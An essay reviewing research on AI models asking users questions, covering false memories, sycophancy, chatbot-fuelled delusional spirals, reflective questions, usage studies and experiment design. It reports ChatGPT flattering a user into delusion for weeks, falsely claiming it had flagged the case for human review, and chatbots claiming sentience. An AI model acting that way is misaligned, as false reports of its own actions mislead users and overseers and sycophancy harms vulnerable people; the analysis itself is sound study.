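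The confirming chatbot was an extreme case. Companies don't instruct their assistants to agree with false answers, although sycophantic models may do it anyway. The participants also had reason to trust a police interviewer and little reason to care whether there had been a car. A user thinking about reporting their manager has more at stake and might be more careful.

*Slip Through the Chat* (2025), a follow-up from the same research group, tested a more ordinary situation in which 180 people read an article and some then discussed it with a chatbot. A chatbot that slipped false details into the discussion produced more false memories than a written summary with false details. This supports the idea that conversation makes misinformation more persuasive, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of questions.

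### A conversation of a million words

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that the fate of the world depended on. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), the conversation took more than 300 hours.

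Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he describes how ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to build a tractor beam and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws. Advice like this can reinforce a user's way of seeing things, just as a leading question can. If an assistant offers to draft the warning, the user can discuss who should receive it and how urgent it should sound without asking whether the flaws exist.

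Adler analyzed parts of the transcripts with software that OpenAI had helped develop to detect emotional patterns in chats. In a sample of 200 messages, it labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, according to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Neither figure counts questions, so they don't show how much ChatGPT's follow-up questions contributed. But such frequent agreement suggests that ChatGPT would have accepted almost any answer from Brooks as a basis for the next step.

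The end of the conversation shows that a user's wording can commit the assistant too. Once Brooks realized he had been misled, he told ChatGPT that the incident needed to be reported to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review, which it could not do. A few hours later, Brooks asked for the "status of self report", which presupposed that a report existed. ChatGPT falsely answered that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and that the case was marked for human review.

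The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* found that the phrasing of users' messages affects how sycophantic models are. As its title suggests, users do better to ask than to assert. "Did you report this, and are you able to?" would have been safer than asking for the status.

Adler's recommendations include making chatbots honest about what they can do, staffing support teams properly, using the detection software in practice instead of only in research, and having companies encourage users to start new chats more often. The last bears directly on how a way of seeing things becomes fixed, because in a new chat the model no longer has weeks of shared assumptions to build on. OpenAI says it already encourages this, and has acknowledged that its safeguards work less well in long conversations. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025) reports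 that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behavior at Anthropic, has likewise said that chatbots can have trouble recognizing when a long conversation has become absurd.

Starting a new chat may not remove the old frame. The product may remember earlier chats, or the user may open with "As we established, my formula breaks encryption."

Brooks broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini hadn't taken part in the previous three weeks, which fits the idea that the accumulated conversation was part of the problem. But Gemini was also a different model, and Brooks may already have had doubts when he turned to it.

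This case shows that a chatbot can reinforce a false belief for weeks in someone with no history of mental illness, but it doesn't show which part of ChatGPT's behavior was responsible. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks, praised him, invented facts and prompted him to continue, all in the same conversation. Nobody knows what he would have believed if it had behaved the same way but asked him no questions.

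### Studies of delusional conversations

TechCrunch's *How chatbot design choices are fueling AI delusions* (2025) reports that mental health experts were concerned about constant follow-up questions, along with flattery and chatbots' use of "I" and "you". A forum post, *A Simple Model of AI Psychosis*, proposes that questions at the end of replies encourage people to keep expanding on their ideas, and that flattery raises their opinion of themselves. These are reasonable hypotheses, but neither source tests them.

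*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of real cases. It covers 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o, provided by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or by their families. The researchers defined 28 codes, such as the user expressing a delusion or the chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used a Gemini model to apply them to every message. On a sample, the model's labels matched human labels about as well as the humans' labels matched one another, though its accuracy varied a lot between codes.

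None of the 28 codes covers questions, so the study can't show whether chatbots asked more questions as delusions grew. It did find that 36% of chatbot messages summarized what the user had said, and 37.5% gave the user or their ideas grand significance. Moore and colleagues often saw chatbots restate an idea, extend it and then tell the user how important it was. In one example, the chatbot ends by asking whether to explore the user's idea about AI sentience more deeply, because it is "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". A user who accepts that offer also accepts that the idea is important.

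The study also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and about four times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot may also invite more of them and stay longer anyway. Moore and colleagues describe the results as correlations and call for research on causes. Everyone in the sample had reported harm and shown signs of delusion, so there is no comparison with users who had similar conversations and were fine.

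An assistant can also reinforce a user's way of seeing things without asking any questions. *AI Psychosis* (2026) includes a paraphrased conversation between GPT-5 and a simulated user, based on a Reddit user, who imagines a life that feels more real than their own. GPT-5 replies that a character called Mira feels "like someone who's been real all along", and later that the imagined life feels "unmistakably real". The user talks about putting the story on the page, so GPT-5 may have been treating it as fiction. Part of the difficulty is that a reply that would encourage a novelist can also confirm a delusion.

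Even a correction can leave the user's way of seeing things unchanged if it uses the user's vocabulary. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one person who rated GPT-5's replies to users with conspiracy beliefs noted that a single sentence could both redirect the user and reinforce the delusion.

Simulated users allow fairer comparisons between models because every model can be tested with the same user. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London invented a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did much more to discourage them. The difference is evidence that a company's choices affect what its chatbot says, but the test couldn't measure any effect on a user's beliefs because a simulated user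 has none.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) also cautions that even when a reply seems to encourage a delusion, the user might have become just as delusional with another reply, and that contradicting the user, the obvious alternative, often doesn't work. To show that questions affect beliefs, researchers would have to randomly assign people to assistants that differ only in the questions they ask, then measure what the people believe. They could do this safely by studying everyday disagreements, such as one about a changed deadline, instead of delusions.

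### Questions that loosen a frame

If contradicting people often fails, a question may work better, because the person has to do the reasoning. Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023) by having 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically sound. Some had no help, some got an explanation from an AI system, and others got the same information phrased as a question.

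Suppose someone argues that violent games make children violent because a neighbor's son plays them and got into a fight. An assistant could explain that one case can't support a claim about all children, or it could ask, "If one boy who plays these games got into a fight, does it follow that the games make children violent?" In the experiment, people who got questions were better at recognizing flawed arguments than people who got explanations or no help.

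This is encouraging, but the AI system was always right, so every question pointed people towards a correct judgment. If the system had been wrong, its questions might have misled people just as effectively. The task also had correct answers, while there may be no correct answer to whether a manager has been unfair.

Research on human judgment suggests that a reflective question can be useful without pointing towards the right answer. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with strong views on the death penalty two studies, one supporting each side. People usually rate the study that agrees with them more highly, and telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to change this. They were much less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. The researchers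 could give supporters and opponents the same instruction because it didn't depend on who was right.

A similar question can weaken the effect of a number someone else has suggested. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) took a used car to German car experts, mentioned a high or a low price, and asked what the car was worth. The experts' estimates were much higher after the high price. When the researchers first asked what might be wrong with the suggested price, the gap between the two groups shrank by about two-thirds.

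In the deadline example, the same method would give the question "What would you expect to see if the new date had nothing to do with you?" The user might realize that everyone's date would then have moved, which they can check. That question is more useful than "Are you sure?", which only invites them to say yes.

Reflective questions can also help people work out what they want. Tix (2024), in a dissertation on assistants that write one-page documents, argues that asking follow-up questions before writing has clear benefits. User ratings may not measure how useful such questions are, since a question that unsettles a belief may be useful but unpleasant.

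An assistant can sometimes offer another way of seeing a situation without asking a question. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that start from what a person would probably think and show how the AI's reasoning differs. People who received these explanations improved their own decision-making skills more than people who received ordinary ones, and their decisions were no less accurate. In the deadline example, the assistant could say, "It can feel personal when a manager moves a date without asking, but dates often move because a client has asked for it." The user gets the alternative immediately and doesn't have to guess what the assistant is hinting at.

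### Is questioning an assumption also steering?

An assistant can't question everything a user assumes, so it has to choose which assumptions to question. When a user is angry with their manager, it might ask whether the manager had good reasons, but never whether the user was right to be angry. If it made the same choice for millions of people, it would nudge many of them towards giving managers the benefit of the doubt, even if every question were polite and open-ended. This influence would be hard to notice because each user would feel that they had reached the conclusion alone. A question can therefore steer someone more effectively than a stated opinion.

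This objection is right that no question is neutral, but that doesn't mean the assistant should ask nothing. If it writes the complaint to HR without asking, it also supports a way of seeing the situation, the one in the user's first message. The user may have typed that message in a hurry, or an earlier question may have suggested that view to them. Not asking is also a choice that an assistant would make for millions of people.

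The assistant therefore has to choose between better and worse ways of influencing the user. A question steers the user less if the assistant would accept either answer and act differently depending on which it gets. For example, the answer to "Did the change affect anyone else?" could strengthen or weaken the user's case, while "Don't you think she was just doing her job?" presses the user to agree.

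Imagining the same conversation from the other side also helps. If the manager wrote that an employee was making a fuss about a new deadline, the assistant should be just as ready to ask how the change had affected the employee. An assistant that questions employees' accounts but accepts managers' accounts is taking sides, even if each question sounds open.

Equal treatment doesn't require doubting every claim equally. Someone who describes a partner who controls their money and reads their messages may already have spent years looking for innocent explanations. Asking for another could push them back into a way of seeing things they have only just left. The assistant could instead ask "What has he done that worried you?", which neither presupposes manipulation nor casts doubt on it. The opposite mistake is to supply an explanation the user hasn't offered. Anthropic tries to prevent this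 by telling Claude not to attribute disordered eating to a trauma the user hasn't mentioned.

The assistant can also show its influence by explaining why it is asking. Saying "I'm asking because a client may have set the date, and then the email should ask for help instead" lets the user see what the assistant suspects and reject it in a few words. This loses some of the benefit that Danry and colleagues found, since the user no longer has to work out the point alone. But it is safer when the assistant might be wrong, as it often will be about a manager whom only one person has described.

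Finally, a user who has already thought about the manager's reasons, or who just wants the email, shouldn't have to defend their view of the situation to get it. The assistant can write the email they asked for, mention once that the date may have come from a client, and drop the subject if the user doesn't take it up.

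## How to test whether a question serves the user

Four checks can catch many bad questions before an assistant asks them:

1. Would different answers change the next reply? "Should the email be clear?" fails, because everyone would say yes, and so the value of asking is zero.
2. Is the user the only one who can answer? The assistant should first look in the conversation, attached files and any connected calendar.
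3. Does the wording leave every reasonable answer open? "How long has she been ignoring your workload?" fails, because it presupposes that she has been ignoring it.
4. Can the user ignore the question without losing part of what they asked for?

The table applies these checks to five questions. The last two are hard cases.

| Question | Answers change the reply | Only the user knows | Wording is open | User can ignore it | Grade |
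|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the new deadline?", when the user has pasted the manager's message | Yes | No | Yes | No | Don't ask |
| "One phrase in this email could annoy her. Want to know which?" | No, nearly everyone would say yes | No, the answer is predictable | Yes | No | Don't ask; name the phrase |
| "I've asked for the old date back. Would you rather ask for help meeting the new one?", below a finished draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask |
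| "How old is your child, and what do they weigh?", before giving a dose of medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ask |
| "What parts of your current job feel hardest to give up?", to someone considering a new career | Perhaps | Yes | Mostly | Only if the reply also gives advice | Ask, after some advice |

The medicine question fails the last check because a parent who ignores it doesn't get a dose, but the danger of a wrong guess justifies asking anyway.

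The career question comes from Borah and colleagues, who invented a user worried about regretting a career change. The question assumes that the user will find something about their current job hard to give up. The user's worry mostly supports this, although they might only be afraid that the new career won't work out. The answer may not change the assistant's advice much, but it could help the user decide. The first check for a reflective question should therefore be whether different answers could change what the user thinks or does. If the question comes after a few useful suggestions, the user can ignore it and still have advice, which they wouldn't get if the question were the whole reply.

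These checks rely on guesses about how users will react. To find out how they actually react, researchers have to compare many conversations.

### Curiosity in real conversations

Borah and colleagues studied "curiosity-oriented" questions, which invite the user to explore missing knowledge, a cause, an alternative, their own assumptions, another person's view or an imagined change. This category includes most reflective questions. The researchers compared them with questions that manage the task or keep the conversation going, such as "What format should I use?" and "Would you like me to continue?"

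The study used four public collections of conversations. WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT contain chats between people and models. In OASST1, volunteers wrote the assistant's side, so it serves as a comparison. Software picked out possible questions, and GPT-5 mini identified the ones the assistant was asking the user and sorted them by type. On a sample, its labels matched people's 92% of the time on whether a question was curiosity-oriented.

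| Collection | Real questions to the user | Share that were curiosity-oriented | Extra words in the user's next message | Change in messages showing curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 50,989 | 39% | +11.3 | +12.1 points |
| OASST1 | 3,116 | 28% | −0.2 | +1.5 points |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 159,918 | 21% | +5.9 | +9.5 points |
| ShareGPT | 21,462 | 29% | +3.3 | +13.7 points |

Borah and colleagues describe curiosity-oriented questions as rare, at 17–28% of all questions. That seems to be a share of everything the software picked out, including lines from stories and quizzes. Their counts put the share of real questions to the user at 21–39%, as shown in the table. Most of the curiosity-oriented questions asked about missing information, causes or further possibilities. Far fewer asked about the user's assumptions or another person's view.

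The share also varied between models, at 54% for GPT-4, 48% for Claude 2, 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20% for the smallest Llama 2 model. These are shares of the questions each model asked, so a model that rarely asked questions could still score highly. The models also had different users and requests, and all are now several generations old.

The last two columns of the table come from comparisons of users' next messages. The researchers paired each curiosity-oriented question with another kind of question from the same family of models, on the same broad topic and in a similar conversation. In the three collections of real chats, users wrote more after the curiosity-oriented questions and showed curiosity more often. But they weren't consistently more likely to ask a question. The rate rose by 2 percentage points in WildChat and fell by 3.5 in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

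Some of this difference is almost inevitable. "What do you think caused the argument?" takes a sentence or two to answer, while "Would you like me to continue?" needs only a "yes". A longer answer doesn't show that the user gained anything from giving it.

The pairs weren't very similar either. Users were already writing longer messages before the curiosity-oriented questions, so they may have been more interested to begin with. In a related analysis, the questions had the largest apparent effect on users who had just shown the most engagement, so the questions may build on existing interest more than they create it.

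The results were less favorable over later turns. The researchers followed a smaller sample of conversations for five user messages after the question. Users who had been asked a curiosity-oriented question showed slightly less curiosity than the others in the first three messages, about the same in the fourth, and 1.4 percentage points more in the fifth. All five differences were small enough to be due to chance, so although Borah and colleagues call the late rise encouraging, the data fit equally well with no lasting effect.

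The paired comparison found more curiosity in the first of those five messages. The two analyses used different samples, LLM judges and definitions of curiosity, so the immediate benefit may depend on how researchers measure it.

### What people said they wanted

Borah and colleagues also asked 50 people in the United States to compare three replies to a user's message. The replies were a direct answer, an ordinary question (such as an offer to continue), and a curiosity-oriented question. The study reports 230 judged items, but these appear to be 230 judgments of 93 different items, with two or three people judging each item.

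The participants mostly preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, but they more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them curious or keep them talking. They were most open to questions when the user wanted advice or help with creative work or research, and less open when the user wanted an explanation. Reflective questions and questions that suggested new possibilities did best, and questions about causes did worst.

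This is useful evidence against asking a question instead of answering. It is less useful for judging questions asked after an answer, because no reply contained both. The order of the replies never changed, so some people may have favored the direct answer because it came first. The participants also judged messages that someone else had written, and a person who is unsure about leaving a job might welcome a question that a stranger finds tiresome.

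The researchers then defined a useful question. For item *i* and participant *a*:

uᵢₐ = 1 if Cᵢₐ = 1, Fᵢₐ = 1 and Bᵢₐ = 0; otherwise uᵢₐ = 0

C is 1 if the question made the participant curious. F is 1 if they thought the assistant should or could ask a follow-up question. B is 1 if they found the question burdensome or unsafe. A question counted as useful overall if at least two people, and at least two-thirds of those who judged it, found it useful. It counted as not useful if the same thresholds were met by people who did not find it useful.

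By this standard, 18 questions were useful, 39 were not, and people disagreed about the other 36. That success rate is low considering that the researchers had chosen many of the messages because a question seemed likely to help.

The formula sensibly treats a burden as a reason not to ask, but it measures only one kind of usefulness, which is whether a question makes people curious. A clarifying question could lead to the right email and would fail if it made nobody curious. The participants also never answered the questions or saw what the assistant would have done next, so they could judge only whether a question looked useful.

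Finally, the researchers tried to predict which questions people would find useful, using the 57 items on which people agreed. Always guessing "not useful" was right 68.5% of the time. That was more accurate than classifiers based on the words in the message and the question (66.8%), the kind of request (65.2%), or the kind of question (56.2%).

Unlike the constant guess, the classifiers identified some useful questions. Given one useful question and one that wasn't, the word-based classifier ranked the useful one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The kind of request predicted usefulness slightly better than the kind of question did. This is only weak evidence that when an assistant asks matters more than what kind of question it asks, because there were only 18 useful examples.

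It is easy to make a model ask more questions. In a small trial with 80 messages, GPT-5 mini asked a question in 7.5% of its replies when instructed to answer directly and in 96% when instructed to ask if needed. The researchers didn't test whether those questions helped users.

### Fuller answers for whom?

Surveys provide stronger evidence about what follow-up questions draw out of people, because researchers can assign the questions at random. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot survey 1,800 people about the country's most important problem, the economy, their news sources and their jobs. One group got no follow-up questions. The chatbot told a second group how it had interpreted their answers, for example as being about inflation, and asked "Is that correct?" It asked a third group for more detail, with questions such as "Could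 you tell me more?"

Asking people for more detail about the country's problems and the economy led them to give more specific answers and explain their reasons more often. But other people had also used most of the extra words, so by that measure the answers added little new information to the survey.

People who got these requests rated the survey slightly worse for ease, frustration and satisfaction, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. These ratings probably understate the burden, because only people who finished the survey gave them. According to the study's online appendix, 88 people dropped out of the group that got requests for detail, compared with 64 in the confirmation group and 43 in the group without follow-ups. The same number finished in each group, so the dropout rates were about 13%, 10% and 7%. The average interview lasted 5.9 minutes with requests for detail and 3.1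 minutes without follow-ups.

The chatbot was supposed to ask for more only when an answer was vague or irrelevant, but it asked after at least 96% of answers. It used an older model based on GPT-3, and a current one might be more selective.

The confirmation questions had a different weakness. People accepted the chatbot's interpretations 92–96% of the time, depending on the topic, but human coders who checked a sample agreed with those interpretations only 61–91% of the time. Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to people's tendency to say yes. A "yes" to an assistant's question "So you want the old deadline back?" is therefore weaker evidence of what the user wants than a preference stated in the user's own words.

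The survey also differs from an assistant in that its questions served the researcher, who wanted detailed answers and so benefited from the extra three minutes. A user who spends three minutes giving an assistant more detail benefits only if the reply improves.

### Feeling helped and being helped

People can misjudge what helps them. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching physics to 149 Harvard students. In one class, the students listened to a polished lecture that included worked problems. In the other, they tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. Both classes used the same handouts and solutions, and every student attended one class of each kind.

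After each class, the students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. In interviews with 17 of them, 15 described the active class as disjointed and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that the students mistook the effort of working on problems for a sign of poor learning, and the smoothness of the lecture for a sign of good learning.

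A reflective question takes similar effort to answer. A user may feel more helped by a finished email than by "What reasons might she have had for moving the date?", even if the question would have led to a better email. So the preference for direct answers that Borah and colleagues found doesn't prove that the questions were useless.

Later studies of teaching show that the pattern isn't universal. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in active classes felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lectures. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. These students were older and more experienced, and may have been better at judging their own learning.

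This argument is also easy to abuse. Deslauriers and colleagues had test scores, so they could overrule the students' impressions. Without a similar measure, a company could defend any annoying question by saying that users don't know what is good for them. Many users also don't want to learn anything from the exchange. For someone who just needs an email sent, the effort may only be a burden.

### What each measure misses

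No single number can show that a question helped. The table compares six common candidates.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reply rate | People are able and willing to answer | Whether the answer improved anything, and whether people replied out of politeness |
| Session length | How long people stayed | Whether they were making progress, fixing mistakes or trying to leave |
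| Immediate preference | Which reply people liked at the time | Mistakes they didn't notice, and benefits that come later |
| Task success | Whether the result met the stated goal | The effort it took, and whether the goal was the right one |
| Later regret | How the exchange looks once people know the consequences | Luck, forgotten details, and people who don't respond |
| LLM judge | Whether a question fits a written description | What the user already knew, and what happened after the chat |

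Reply rates are popular because they are easy to collect, but people may reply to questions that have little value. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) used clicks to study the clarifying questions in a web search engine. Specific questions such as "who are you shopping for?" got far more clicks than vaguer ones. But when the search engine asked which version of Windows people wanted, "Windows 10" got over ten times as many clicks as the other versions. If one answer is that common, the search engine could often have shown results for Windows 10 without asking and let users who wanted another version say so.

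People may also answer questions because they are paid to. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), paid workers answered an average of 11.4 questions per product while helping a system work out which product they had in mind. This was an assigned task, so the result doesn't show that shoppers would answer as many. *Conversational Information Seeking* warns that page design matters too. A question with a large button may get more clicks than a better question in small type.

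Long sessions are just as ambiguous, because a student who mostly accepts suggestions may do little reasoning, as Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking Is Not Writing*. They gave 65 secondary-school students either a chatbot that questioned weak points in their essays or a more general educational chatbot. Discussion of ideas made up 56% of the dialogue with the questioning chatbot and 44% with the other. These percentages are more informative than the length of the chat because they describe what the students did with the time. About 40% of all the students improved their essay scores, but the study was too small to show whether the questions caused any improvement.

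Immediate preference is also a problem because a question can make people less critical of what follows. Zheng and colleagues found this in an experiment, where people who had answered clarifying questions also felt less need to double-check (5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.7 in the other group). Even people who accept a recommendation may not approve of it, since participants left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the error.

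Task success avoids some of these problems, but it assumes the task was worth doing. If leading questions persuade a user to file a complaint about a manager who did nothing wrong, a clear and well-argued complaint would count as a success. The user's later regret might reveal that mistake, but regret also depends on luck. A user may regret sending a good email because the manager was in a bad mood.

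An LLM judge can cheaply label thousands of questions, as long as the label describes something visible in the text. It is less suited to judging whether a question was worth asking. In Borah and colleagues' study, only 62% of people's judgments matched the most common answer to whether the assistant should ask the curiosity-oriented question. A judge can't match the right answer when people don't agree on one. A label's name may also be misleading, as with DarkBench's "user retention" score, which measures friendliness.

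### A better experiment

The most direct test is to let an assistant write its reply as usual, then randomly keep or remove the question before the user sees it. The two groups would have the same kinds of users and requests on average, so a difference between them would be due to the question. None of the studies of chat logs can isolate the question's effect this way, because the models chose when to ask.

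A closing offer is easy to remove because the rest of the reply is complete. A clarifying question is often the whole reply, so the group that doesn't see the question should get the assistant's best guess instead. A third group could get the guess with its assumption stated, to show whether asking is better than the easiest alternative.

The experiment should measure four things:

1. The result. People who don't know which group an email came from should judge whether it makes the request the user needed.
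2. The time spent. This should run from the first message until the user has something they can use, and include reading the question, answering it and correcting a wrong draft.
3. Any change of view. Both groups should say afterward how likely they think it is that the manager acted unfairly. Asking this beforehand could itself make people reflect, and random assignment makes it unnecessary.
4. The user's later judgment. A week later, the researchers should show people in both groups the reply with the question in it, and ask whether they would want the assistant to include it.

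Part of the experiment needs invented cases in which the researchers know the truth, because a change of view can be right or wrong. In half of these cases, a client moved the deadline. In the other half, the manager moved it for this employee alone, without good reason. A good question should bring people closer to the truth in both halves. A question that only makes people more forgiving would help in the first half and do harm in the second.

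The invented cases could also include a deliberate error in the draft, to test whether answering a question makes people less careful. People must be able to find the error. When Zheng and colleagues tried two kinds of error on 21 people, six noticed a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, but only one noticed a false fact.

The later judgment is practical to collect. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) surveyed people after a chatbot session and again seven days later. At first, 62% of those who had used the chatbot reported a sudden insight, compared with 19% of the control group. After a week, the figures were 56% and 23% among those who responded. People who found a session useless may be less likely to answer the second survey, so researchers should report how many people in each group did not respond.

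One conversation can't show whether people get used to questions, start to skip them or come to rely on them. To find out, researchers would have to keep each person in the same group for weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) shows that this is feasible. Its participants were told to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day for 28 days.

The analysis should include everyone in each group, even those who ignored the question or left. If researchers looked only at people who answered, they would compare the users most willing to answer with everybody else. They would also miss the small burden on everyone who read the question and didn't need it.

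Such an experiment needs many people, because the effect of one question is probably small. Suppose that 70% of users without the question end up with an email that suits them, and the question raises this to 75%. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here n is about 1,250, or 2,500 people in total, compared with 180 in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. For an AI company with millions of users, that is a tiny sample.

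Suppose the group that gets the question sends 20% more messages and takes a minute longer, but its emails are no better and most people say a week later that they would rather not have been asked. The question would look like a success if judged by reply rate and session length, although it wasted people's time. If the emails were clearly better and people were glad of the question a week later, the extra minute would probably be worth it, even if the question had irritated them at first.

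Researchers shouldn't stop an assistant from asking a child's weight before it gives a medication dose, or experiment on someone in a crisis. For other questions, they should decide in advance to compare results for newcomers and experienced users, and for quick requests and personal decisions. Otherwise, a question that helps only newcomers could look worthless when the results are averaged across all users.
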